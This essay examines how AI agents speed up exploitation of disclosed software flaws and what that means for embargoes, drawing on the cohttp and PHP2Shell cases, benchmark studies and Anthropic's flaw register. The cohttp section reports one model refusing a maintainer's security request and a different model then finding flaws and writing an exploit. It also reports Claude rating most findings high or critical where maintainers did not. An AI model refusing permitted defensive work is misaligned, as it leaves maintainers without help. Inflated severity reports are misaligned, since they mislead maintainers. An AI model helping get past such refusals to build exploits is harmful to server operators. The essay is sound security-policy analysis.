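Silvanovich (2026), in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, says that most vendors making an urgent repair lose time in testing and delivery rather than in writing the fix. A badly tested update can leave a phone unable to start or to receive the next update, so vendors often release updates to a few users at a time.

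She recommends preparing ways to protect users before a full patch is ready. One is a feature flag, a switch in the software that the vendor can change from its own server. Apple used one in 2019 to turn off group calls in FaceTime after a serious flaw became known. The vendor can test both settings in advance, and switching between them takes very little data. But vendors built these emergency systems for small numbers of flaws, and Project Zero now reports several a week in some products. A feature flag also works only if the device contacts its maker regularly, and an old hospital scanner may never do that.

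## The cohttp flaw: what a model can do with a hint

Project Zero now assumes that attackers can turn a fix into an exploit almost at once. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, thinks they may not need the fix. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a flaw he had just repaired in cohttp, a library that OCaml programmers use to build web servers. The flaw let an outsider read files that a server was not meant to share.

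Most of these dates come from the advisory in CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026):

- 11 August 2026: OCaml's security team receives a private report. The announcement *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* credits the discovery to Sapphire Livingstone, and Madhavapeddy says it involved Anthropic's model Claude Fable.
- 14 August: Madhavapeddy puts a proposed fix on GitHub so that other people can review it. About ten minutes later, his website starts to receive probes for the same type of flaw.
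- 20 August: cohttp 6.3.0 comes out with the fix. (Madhavapeddy's post, dated 22 August, says "today".)
- 29 August: the flaw gets a CVE entry.

So for six days anyone could read the fix, but users had no release that contained it. People who get cohttp through the Debian operating system waited longer. Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still listed every version of cohttp that Debian distributes as vulnerable after the CVE entry appeared.

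Nobody knows who sent the probes, and Madhavapeddy does not report that any of them succeeded. He concludes that automated watchers follow public repositories. The timing is consistent with this, and a watcher could easily have found the author's website from his name on the fix. But scanners try this old and common type of flaw on web servers of every kind, and Madhavapeddy's timeline doesn't include a count of similar probes from before the fix, so the timing could be a coincidence. The sender might also have been a curious researcher, or somebody who had found the flaw independently.

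### What the rumour contained

Madhavapeddy also ran a small experiment before studying the patch in detail. He pointed Claude Fable at the affected code and asked it to look into the general type of flaw. Fable refused on security grounds. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro complied and found several related flaws. His agent then wrote an exploit for a test server in under a minute. Fable's refusal delayed a maintainer only for as long as it took him to switch models, and an attacker could presumably switch just as quickly.

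In a social-media post, Madhavapeddy (2026) wrote that "the fix is less important than the knowledge of its existence", but his agent also had the library, the relevant code and the type of flaw. That much detail is the third of the six levels in the Lantern table. The test also had no control. Livingstone had already found the flaw with a model, so an agent might have found it without a hint in a general search of cohttp. The hint presumably saved time, but one trial can't show how much.

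The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took the post as evidence that current embargo practices no longer work, citing a comment from Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. Rclone had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the month before his comment. Roughly three quarters contained something worth looking at. The wait for a CVE ID had grown from two or three days to three or four weeks. These figures show that a maintainer is short of time, which makes every exploit more dangerous, but they don't show attackers working from hints.

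Schneier (2026) quoted both men in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* and added only that a rumour is now enough for an agent. In 2001 he had argued that a vague report was not enough to make a vendor act, but if Madhavapeddy is right, one may now be enough for an attacker.

### What a short description adds

Researchers have tested hints more systematically, though mostly with models that are now old. The most quoted result comes from a very small test. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 known flaws in websites, Python packages and other open-source software. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) when given a description of the flaw, but only one (7%) without it.

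The description helped GPT-4 exploit flaws as well as find them. Without it, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them.

The 87% is the share of flaws the agent exploited at least once in five tries, and a single try worked 40% of the time. The agent could also search the web, so it may have found other people's accounts of a flaw in addition to the description it was given. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none of the flaws even with the descriptions.

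Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, built a much larger test from 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects, nearly all of them memory errors. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. It receives one of four amounts of information:

- Level 0: the source code alone.
- Level 1: the code and a written description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long.
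- Level 2: also a record of where the program crashed.
- Level 3: also the patch and the repaired code.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and about 9% at level 1. It did better still with the crash record and the patch. The description made success nearly three times as likely, compared with thirteen times in the earlier test. That test covered only 15 flaws, so its ratio could easily have been very different.

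CyberGym's descriptions were also unusually informative. Wang and colleagues left out flaws whose records didn't give enough information, such as a rough location and a cause. A real CVE entry can contain much less. OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) describes the cohttp flaw in one sentence, which names the library, the affected versions and the type of flaw.

Both tests may overstate how much a hint helps an attacker, because they count only the intended flaw. An attacker without a hint can use any flaw that works. In CyberGym, agents trying to reproduce known flaws accidentally crashed the repaired versions of the software 759 times, and some of those crashes came from flaws that nobody had reported.

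GPT-5 had the best score in the 2025 paper, at 22%. Agents have improved a great deal since. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), a study from November, describes CyberGym's recommended sample of ten tasks as a mix of ones that leading agents usually solve and ones they rarely solve. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor with 920 flaws, each of which an agent must find, prove and repair.

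The value of a hint should change as models improve. For a model that can find most flaws unaided, a description mostly saves time. A weak model can't use one, as the nine scores of zero in 2024 suggest. Hints matter most to the models in between, and that group changes every few months.

### What a patch adds

Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, tested what an agent can do with all the public information about a flaw. Their system, CVE-Genie, starts from a CVE entry and collects the patch, any advisories and any published proof of concept. It then installs the vulnerable software and writes both an exploit and a program to check that the exploit works. It succeeded for 428 of 841 flaws (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. An earlier project needed 43 people and over 3,600 hours to reproduce 368 memory flaws in Linux.

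CVE-Genie used published proofs of concept where it could, so its 51% doesn't show how much a model can do with a CVE entry alone. On the other hand, much of the difficulty was in installing the software, a step that an attacker who already has a running copy can skip. In a trial with 60 flaws, the best model set up the software correctly for only 32.

The clearest evidence on patches is *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, February 2026), a study of 100 Linux kernel flaws that people had already shown to be exploitable. The researchers gave an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max only the patch for each flaw, with no internet access, and asked for a proof of concept. The agent produced one for 56 of the flaws. It took 19 minutes and $4 per flaw on average, and no success took longer than 34 minutes. A second run succeeded on 52 flaws, and further runs on the remaining failures brought the total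 to 64.

The model had probably not just memorized published exploits. It succeeded 52% of the time on flaws patched after its training data ended and 59% of the time on older ones, a difference that could be chance. It reproduced only 29% of race conditions, flaws that appear only when two operations happen at just the wrong moment, compared with 64% of the other flaws.

The table collects the results. The studies used different flaws and different tests of success, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

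| Study | Model | What the agent received | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | The software and web search | 7% | |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | The same, with a CVE description | 87% in five tries, 40% per try | $8.80 per exploit |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Source code | 3.5% | |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Source code and a description | About 9% | About $2 per attempt |
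| Ullah and colleagues | Several | Everything public about the CVE | 51% | $2.77 per CVE |
| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | The patch without its written explanation | 39% | |
| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | The patch with its explanation | 56% | $4 per attempt, about $7 per success |

### What is still worth withholding

None of these experiments tested the vaguest hint, that a flaw exists in a named product. The security trainer Louis Nyffenegger describes two such cases in an article for his company, PentesterLab (2026). He recalls that researchers mentioned a serious flaw in the Java library Fastjson before they published the details, and that other people had working exploits before the full account came out. Much the same happened with a flaw in WordPress. These announcements attracted attention as well as giving information, and nobody counts the announcements that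 lead to no exploit. Still, the two cases make Project Zero's early notices, which name the product but not the type of flaw, look riskier than they did when the team introduced them in 2025.

Once the product and the type of flaw are public, withholding a proof of concept delays attackers less than it used to. Madhavapeddy cites an attack on marimo, a tool for Python programmers, that began nine hours after the advisory, when no proof of concept was public. Attackers can learn even more from the patch. The one-sentence CVE entry for cohttp hid nothing from a capable attacker, because the fix had been on GitHub for 15 days. It mostly left out what an administrator would need to judge the danger.

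A good counterargument is that published exploit code works for people who can't build an agent or don't know which flaws are worth attacking. CVE-Genie needed several cooperating agents, and OpenAI's o3 working alone could not complete the whole process for any flaw. Pu and colleagues measured only inputs that crash the Linux kernel, which are well short of exploits that take control of it. Modern defences make it difficult to get from a crash to control.

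But once one person has done the difficult part and built a working exploit, thousands of others can run it. Ullah and colleagues also published CVE-Genie's source code, so an attacker doesn't have to design such a system from scratch. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, left their instructions to the model out of the public version of their paper.

*Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms*, from the security newsletter tl;dr sec, reports a test on a hardened target. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 American and Chinese models attack a realistic company network without human help. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both completed the attack, and the firm expected most models to reach that level within six months. A well-defended network may still stop the average model for now, but an AI lab's rules need to last longer than six months.

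In the attacker's calculation, F is the fixed cost of getting a working exploit. For the 56 kernel flaws that the agent reproduced on the first attempt, the patch had already reduced the first part of F to a few dollars, so a published proof of concept would have saved an attacker perhaps 15 minutes. For the 36 flaws that the agent never reproduced, a proof of concept would have given an attacker something the model could not. In both groups, a complete exploit would save an attacker more than a proof of concept would.

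Before publishing, an AI lab could check which group a flaw belongs to by giving publicly available models the draft advisory and the patch, and seeing whether they produce a working exploit. If they do, the lab gains little by withholding the details. If they repeatedly fail, the proof of concept is worth holding back until operators have installed the fix. The result would need an expiry date, because the models available three months later may be able to exploit the flaw.

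For private reports to maintainers, however, OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide from an open-source security foundation, urges finders to include a patch and a proof of concept. These save the maintainer time and don't help attackers unless the report leaks.

### Repairing software in public

Open-source maintainers often publish a fix before they release it, because the people who review and test it work in public. Madhavapeddy made his fix public to get more reviewers, and says that it would normally be reasonable to do this for a few days, with a release in a week or two. The wait is longer in Linux, where a fix first enters the main version of the kernel, then maintainers copy it into older supported versions, and then distributors such as Ubuntu and Android copy it into theirs. According to Pu and colleagues, this often takes dozens of days, and sometimes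 more than six months when somebody overlooks a fix. The fix is therefore the first public disclosure of the flaw, whatever date the finder and the maintainer have agreed for the advisory.

One remedy is to prepare the fix privately. GitHub offers temporary private copies of a project for this purpose, but Madhavapeddy objects, according to tl;dr sec, that they cut maintainers off from their automated tests. Private work also takes more effort. In the mailing-list discussion where Bagnall described his duplicate reports, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, wrote that his team's private process was "bursting at the seams".

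In June 2026 the Linux Foundation started Akrites, a shared confidential process for disclosing and repairing flaws. OpenUK, a British open-source organisation, points out that vendors pay for it and that its secrecy is in tension with open-source custom. If Akrites supplies the reviewers and tests that small projects lack, it could remove the main reason for publishing fixes early. But having more participants increases the chance of a leak, and a leaked rumour now reveals more than it used to.

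Cohttp's fix was public for six days before it was released, and faster releases would shorten that gap. Google does this well with Chrome, which is one program that updates itself. A library like cohttp is built into other people's products, which its maintainers can't update. Some people have suggested dropping releases and having everyone run the newest code. The Linux developer Willy Tarreau, writing on the same list as Lang, replied that stable versions let developers take risks in other versions without breaking users' systems.

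Tarreau himself removes unneeded details from the commit message, the note that accompanies each change, and releases the fix at once. Developers of the cloud-software project OpenStack similarly avoid describing possible attacks in these messages while a fix is under review, according to G-Research's *invisible work of openstack security bugs*.

Pu and colleagues' results suggest that this helps somewhat. When they removed the commit messages, the agent's success rate fell from 56% to 39%. The entire drop came from flaws whose messages had indicated a real problem. For the 13 patches whose messages did not, the agent succeeded six times whether or not it had the message.

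The experiment may understate the benefit of a vague message, because the agent always knew that the patch fixed a security flaw. A real attacker would first have to find that patch among many ordinary changes. Nyffenegger doubts that this offers much protection, since fatigue doesn't limit how much code a model can read. A vague message can also hurt defenders, because distributors read the same messages to decide which fixes to copy and may overlook one that looks unimportant.

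Nyffenegger goes further, suggesting that maintainers may need cover stories, such as presenting a security fix as a speed improvement. There is some support for this in one of the kernel flaws, whose patch drew attention to the wrong object in memory. The agent did not reproduce that flaw in any version of the experiment. But cover stories would be a bad habit for open source, because reviewers who learn to accept false explanations from honest colleagues will find it harder to catch someone slipping in malicious code.

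By contrast, the maintainers of curl decided to handle reports of low and medium severity entirely in public from 26 October 2026, and to keep only high and critical ones private. Stenberg wrote in his weekly report of 24 October that about ten new reports a day had arrived over the weekend and the following days. The policy reserves private handling for flaws where a few days of secrecy might prevent real harm. But somebody has to judge each report's severity correctly before it becomes public, and at ten reports a day they will often have to do so quickly.

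## PHP2Shell: a two-month embargo that leaked

While curl's maintainers were preparing to handle their less severe reports in public, PHP's maintainers were keeping secret two flaws that hardly anyone would have wanted made public. PHP is the programming language behind WordPress and Wikipedia, and *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) puts its share of all websites at 70%. The two flaws, which became known together as PHP2Shell, are memory errors that, under the right conditions, let a stranger run programs on a web server without logging in. PHP's developers and the finders worked on the problem for about ten weeks, and by the end close to 100 vendors knew about it. The secret leaked two days before the planned release.

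### A flaw that stayed theoretical for two years

PHP's developers had known about part of the problem since 2024. According to the PHP Foundation (2026), in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, a developer noticed the first signs while fixing a fault from the language's first outside security audit in years. The security team thought an attacker might be able to exploit the flaw, but found no way to do it. It drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a non-profit that pays several of PHP's core developers, calls this a "structural failure". The security team is now moving towards majority decisions.

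On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The audit was part of Patch the Planet, a programme OpenAI had started in June to find and repair flaws in open-source software. On 11 August Calif reported that an outsider could use the flaw to take over a server, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. The cloud-security company Wiz sent a report on 24 August and, according to OpenAI, found both flaws independently.

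Volker Dusch, the foundation's AI security engineer, describes the first contact in an interview, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). Calif asked for an urgent meeting and had a small working exploit to show. Once the security team saw it, everyone agreed the problem was real, and fixing it became the top priority.

Schneier argued in 2001 that vendors dismiss a flaw as theoretical until somebody shows them code. PHP's developers left a theoretical flaw unrepaired for about two years, though they didn't dismiss it, and then fixed it ten weeks after seeing an exploit. Because Calif got this result without publishing anything, it is a good reason to send a working demonstration to maintainers, but not to the public, at least for a flaw the maintainers might otherwise put off.

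### Ten weeks of preparation

The flaws were in code that manages memory and errors for nearly every request a PHP server handles. Alexandre Daubois, who had joined the foundation in July to help handle security reports, writes in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026) that the fix for the first flaw touched 390 files. Dusch said that missing a single instance of the fault would have meant another release.

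The PHP project publishes source code, and most servers run a copy that somebody else has packaged, so its developers could not protect many users alone. They and their partners told different groups different things:

- Distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat received the patch early so that they could prepare their own packages. The team also helped to adapt it for old versions that PHP no longer supports.
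- Large cloud hosts heard from OpenAI and Wiz where the PHP team had no contacts of its own.
- Firewall vendors such as Cloudflare prepared filters that block suspicious requests before they reach a website, which protects sites whose owners are slow to update.
- Governments heard too. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, names CISA and two White House bodies, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Super Intelligence Force, along with partners in other countries.

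The table lists the main events in order. Chainguard is a company that publishes ready-made copies of open-source software. The entries on it are based on its chief executive's account in Barnes (2026), *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, except for the 07:41 release, whose time comes from the foundation.

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the first flaw |
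| 24 August | Wiz sends its report |
| 27 August | PHP's team opens an advisory |
| 25 September | A developer submits the proposed fix |
| 12 October | PHP reserves two CVE IDs |
| 16 October | A researcher tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP |
| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details; Amazon records a possible attack |
| 18 October | Developers finish the fix |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE IDs begin to circulate online |
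| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes repaired copies of PHP |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes |
| 22 October, 15:00 | The release date everyone had agreed on |

The fix was released 71 days after the first report. Project Zero's current 90-day limit would have given PHP until 9 November. Under the 60-day limit that starts next February, the details would have come out on 10 October, eleven days before the fix, and under the 30-day limit on 10 September, before the developers had submitted the proposed fix. Project Zero would probably have invoked its exception for widespread harm, but PHP's case suggests that 30 days is too short for some flaws even when paid developers work on nothing else.

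A long wait was also risky because several groups had found the flaw within two weeks of each other. Calif's and OpenAI's discoveries were not fully independent, since Calif was using OpenAI's model in OpenAI's programme. Chainguard's experience is more worrying. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says that on 16 October one of the original researchers told the company only that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the flaw using its own tools and a frontier model with a basic instruction to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP.

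None of the experiments on hints tested one this vague. This case is an obviously flawed test because Lorenc is the only witness, Chainguard has expert staff, and nobody did a comparison run without the hint. A tip from a known researcher also suggests that the flaw is serious, which the words alone do not. Still, the case is the best example so far of a product name being enough of a hint.

It also casts doubt on the foundation's own advice. In August, a week after Calif's report, the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warned that vague teasers invite people to look for the bug. It allowed maintainers to announce the date of a coming security release if they left out the component, the symptom and the versions. But such an announcement still identifies the project, and by Lorenc's account, Chainguard started with little more than the project's name.

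### How it leaked

The embargo broke in several places on 20 October. An anonymous user posted about the flaws on the forum Hacker News, citing a reliable source. The post came down, but screenshots of it had already reached other sites. Daubois also lists a leaked screenshot of an attack tool credited to Calif, and a short video of an exploit that was also posted and then removed. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user had not known of any restrictions. If so, somebody who did know had passed the news to a person the embargo did not bind.

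Then the security firm watchTowr confirmed in public that the flaws were real and posted both CVE IDs. It did so while acknowledging that "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday". PHP brought the release forward by 25 hours. Even so, the public knew for about 23 hours that PHP had a critical flaw and could not yet get an official fix. (The Spectre embargo also ended in an early leak.)

Chainguard's early release caused the most argument. Lorenc said Chainguard released early because the flaw had been easy to find and exploit, much was already public, and several security vendors in the group had confirmed attacks. He added that coordinated disclosure rules allow an early release once attacks begin, and that anyone could download the repaired copies, not only customers. Nils Adermann, a board member of the foundation, replied that there were no confirmed exploits and that the vendors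 had reported only probing. Lorenc says he notified the group immediately, while Adermann says Chainguard acted without any communication with the PHP team.

Eric Barnes, who runs the site PHP News, sides with the foundation. He argues that if probing can end an embargo, no embargo can last, because somebody is always probing. Dusch complained that attackers can work out the flaw from a repaired program while most users are still waiting for their own distributor to release the fix.

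Barnes is right about the rule. If each of nearly 100 members can judge the danger for itself, an embargo lasts only as long as the least patient member wants. The harm from this breach is harder to see. By 07:41 the news had been public for more than 16 hours, and if a vague tip was enough for Chainguard, an attacker of similar ability already had more information than that. But the early release can't have helped many people either, since most PHP servers don't use Chainguard's copies.

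### What the rumours got wrong

Daubois concludes that the rumours had the severity right and most of the details wrong. Some of the errors were harmless. People passed around a severity score of 10.0, while the score in PHP's notice was 9.2, and both count as critical. WatchTowr's list of affected versions included PHP 6, which was never released. Daubois also objects to the claim that the flaws went back to version 5.4, because the advisory lists fixes only for versions 8.2 to 8.5 and he had seen no exploit for the old ones. This objection seems too strict, since Wiz, one of the finders, also gave 5.4 as the starting version on release day, and Daubois himself traces the underlying fault further back.

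The most serious error was in the advice. The most common suggestion was to switch off a particular setting, which, according to Daubois, helps against one route to the second flaw but does nothing about the first. None of the write-ups he read mentioned the advisory's main stopgap for the first flaw, which looks risky to anyone who doesn't know the cause. An administrator could therefore have followed the popular advice on the evening of 20 October and left the server open to the flaw that Calif had reported.

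The confusion continued after the release. On 22 October, OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a report from a firm that runs honeypots, still described the feature behind that setting as the way to reach both flaws. Meanwhile, Dusch checked several of the exploit screenshots going around and found that the exploits they showed worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP.

PHP's team could have corrected the advice as soon as the rumours appeared, but the correct stopgap would have pointed attackers towards the cause before a fix was available. Silence was defensible because the release was less than a day away. If it had been a week away, publishing the right stopgap would probably have been better, because administrators were already acting on the wrong one.

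### Many attempts and few successes

The earliest sign of an attack came before the leak, when Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the fixes. EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) reports that Amazon could not tell whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. Someone may have found the flaw independently or heard about it from a member of the circle. The attempt could also have come from a member testing a fix or a filter, since at least one member, Chainguard, was helping to test the fixes that day.

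OffSeq's honeypots received the first request resembling an attack at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about seven hours after the CVE IDs began to circulate, but OffSeq has low confidence in that match. Clearer attempts began at 16:21 the next day, a little over two hours after the release. OffSeq found no requests of the clearer kind in the six weeks before 20 October. However, its network is small, and its honeypots can't show whether an attempt would succeed.

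Attempts to exploit the flaws then multiplied. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses between 21 and 28 October. Only two succeeded, both from the same address on the morning of 28 October, against machines GreyNoise had deliberately left vulnerable. CISA had added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities two days earlier.

Reports of real victims have mostly not held up. Dozens of experts told Greig (2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*) that no attempt had succeeded by 23 October. The security firm Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted it. John Hultquist of Google had no evidence of widespread success but thought limited exploitation might have begun. The headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the exploit as ravaging servers, which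 goes well beyond what these records show.

Attackers were slower here than Project Zero assumes. Skilled firms had exploits before the patch, yet GreyNoise didn't see a successful attack until almost a week after the patch. Defenders' early preparation can't explain why attacks failed on unprotected machines, unless GreyNoise set those machines up late. More likely, the flaws were hard to exploit reliably outside a laboratory, as many of Greig's experts thought.

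The alarm itself caused disruption. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that limited access to their sites. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether it had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". The low damage doesn't settle that question, because either a good response or an exaggerated threat could explain it. On 20 October, administrators had a confirmed critical flaw, no fix and unreliable advice, so taking a sensitive site offline for a day was reasonable.

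### Whether defenders were first

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. No known evidence contradicts this. Amazon's attempt came more than nine weeks after Calif's report, and the honeypots recorded nothing convincing before the leak.

But the evidence also can't establish that defenders learned of the flaws before any attack. The flaws were in PHP for more than a decade, and Bilge and Dumitras found that secret attacks can go unnoticed for years. It is safer to say that defenders learned of the flaws before any known attack.

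OpenAI's wording also gives AI a little too much credit. A human developer found the first signs of the flaw in 2024. The models and the people using them added proof that it was dangerous, which PHP's team had lacked.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI turned the experience into a proposed procedure for critical flaws in widely used software. As Zorz sets it out, the stages are:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use frontier models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
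2. Affected organisations get a head start, so that a distributor can adapt the fix or a security vendor can write filters.
3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help operators install the fix.

Whether an organisation learns of the flaw early depends on whether it protects other people, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Maintainers make the final decision. Each participant gets only what its job requires, which may be a list of warning signs or a working proof of concept. The group reconsiders the disclosure date if attacks begin, the news leaks, a public patch reveals the flaw, or a stalled repair puts users at more risk.

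The third stage deserves more scrutiny than it has had. A government that learns of an unpatched flaw can use it for defence but also for spying, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. The rule of giving each participant only what it needs should therefore apply to government agencies too.

OpenAI has asked for help working out how long embargoes should last, how to weigh early notice against leaks, and how to repair old versions that no longer receive updates. It also asks whether governments or operators should use a flaw to break into and patch machines that they own or manage but can no longer log in to. OpenAI imagines a service that would permanently scan the whole internet and alert owners or patch their systems. Whoever ran it would presumably need a stock of working exploits, which could be stolen.

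The plan exists alongside OpenAI's standing policy, which sets no timetable and usually waits for the maintainer's consent before publishing. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* explains that models will find more complex flaws, which may take longer to repair well. The 390-file fix is an example. Under the policy, a security engineer reviews each automated finding before it goes out. OpenAI may publish without consent to protect its own property, its users or the public interest, and it reserves the right to depart from the policy altogether, so a maintainer who receives a report can't easily predict when the details will be published.

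PHP's two-year delay shows the danger of having no deadline. A working exploit and a coalition of large companies ended the delay, but a lab can't arrange both for each of several thousand flaws. With an ordinary flaw, a maintainer who can't decide between two repairs may never choose one, and a deadline would at least force the choice.

### How many people to tell

Early notice helped in the PHP case. It gave distributors a fix to package and let firewall vendors protect sites whose owners would not update for weeks. If PHP had told nobody, all of this work would have started when attackers could first read the patch.

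Every additional participant also raises the chance of a leak. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking the secret. With 20 organisations the chance of a leak is 18%, and with 100 it is 63%. If the first 20 already protect most websites, including the other 80 more than triples the risk for little extra protection.

One remedy is to tell the smaller organisations only a day or two before the release, so they have less time to leak the secret. This would help less than it seems if leaks are most likely just before a release. The PHP embargo held for ten weeks and broke two days before the planned release, when many people were preparing for it.

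Telling only a small circle about a flaw favours large firms, because they protect the most people and have staff who can handle secrets. They can tell customers that they were safe on the first day, while a small hosting company learns of the flaw from a screenshot. Some of the early access also depended on whom OpenAI and Wiz happened to know. Wiz had a dedicated website and a customer briefing ready on release day. It had earned its early knowledge as a finder of the flaw, but a distributor or cloud host can gain a similar advantage just by being on the list of those told early.

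OpenAI's tests are fairer than the paid access that CERT/CC's sponsors once had, because they depend on what an organisation does for other people. They would be fairer still if maintainers published the list of participants after each release, so that those left out could see why and ask to join the next one.

Writing for the distributor Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI should not override a process built on human trust. Red Hat benefits from that process, but it also does much of the work of getting fixes to users. Trust is easier to maintain among 20 organisations that have worked together for years than among 100 that have not. A firm that can find the flaw overnight also has less reason to wait for the others.

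## Anthropic's register of AI-found flaws

Close to 100 vendors knew about PHP2Shell before the fix came out, and many of them helped prepare for it. A more ordinary flaw may have only one volunteer working on it. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic opened a dashboard where it publishes counts of what happens to its reports of such flaws. Six weeks earlier, it had started Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners use its models to look for flaws in widely used software. The dashboard covers only Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects.

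### From candidate to patch

A candidate is any crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model has found but nobody has checked. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the candidates, prioritizing those that look most serious, and write reports on the real ones. The table compares Anthropic's first counts with its latest.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
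| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after that review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 6.1% of the reported flaws by May and 12.4% by November. Both figures include reports that were only days old, so neither estimates how many reports eventually lead to a fix. The 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May are more useful, because maintainers had had them for at least 164 days by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches were for these flaws, maintainers had fixed only 39% of them, and the other 967 were still open long after Anthropic's 90-day deadline.

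The real number of open flaws may be somewhat lower. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, explains that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches and probably misses some. Anthropic also found that many of its reports duplicated each other, and it removed the duplicates from the November totals. The May total may therefore be too high, and some maintainers must have spent time on the same flaw twice. In May, Anthropic noted that most of its reports were still within the 90 days, but that no longer explains why those flaws are open.

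Between the two dates the count of candidates rose by 14,947, the count of reports by 3,491 and the count of patches by 532. For every patch, there were almost seven new reports and 28 new candidates. (The May figures covered only Mythos Preview, so some of the new candidates may come from counting other models too.)

Anthropic calls human review the slowest step, but a backlog also forms after it. By November, the outside firms had judged 6,009 findings real, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports based on their reviews. Maintainers already knew about some of the remaining 4,147, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many others. Maintainers also seem to be falling behind, since the share of reports they had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%.

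The "real" category is broad enough to include flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

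### What a fingerprint can prove

The dashboard includes a register of 7,349 hash commitments, the fingerprints of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. That is at most one candidate in five. Each entry reveals more as the finding moves through disclosure:

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer | The fingerprint and a commitment date |
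| After it sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| When the disclosure window closes | Also the project, the type of flaw, an identifier and normally the full text behind the fingerprint |

Suppose a model finds that Lantern, an invented picture library, shows the wrong weekday on leap days. Anthropic writes "Lantern 2.4 shows the wrong weekday on 29 February" and runs the sentence through a public function called SHA-3-512, which returns a string of 128 characters. Anthropic publishes only the string at first. When it releases the sentence months later, anybody can run it through the same function and check that the strings match. If Anthropic had changed even one digit of the date, the string would be completely different. To cheat, it would have needed two texts that produce the same string, and finding such a pair would take an ordinary computer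 about 2^256 attempts, far more than is feasible.

Nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint to the text, but people can guess the text and test the guess. If the text contained only a project's name and one of four severity ratings, the 680 projects Anthropic has contacted so far would give 2,720 possible texts. A laptop could try them all in under a second. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the text before computing the fingerprint, so that an attacker has to guess the number as well. The number is published later, along with the text.

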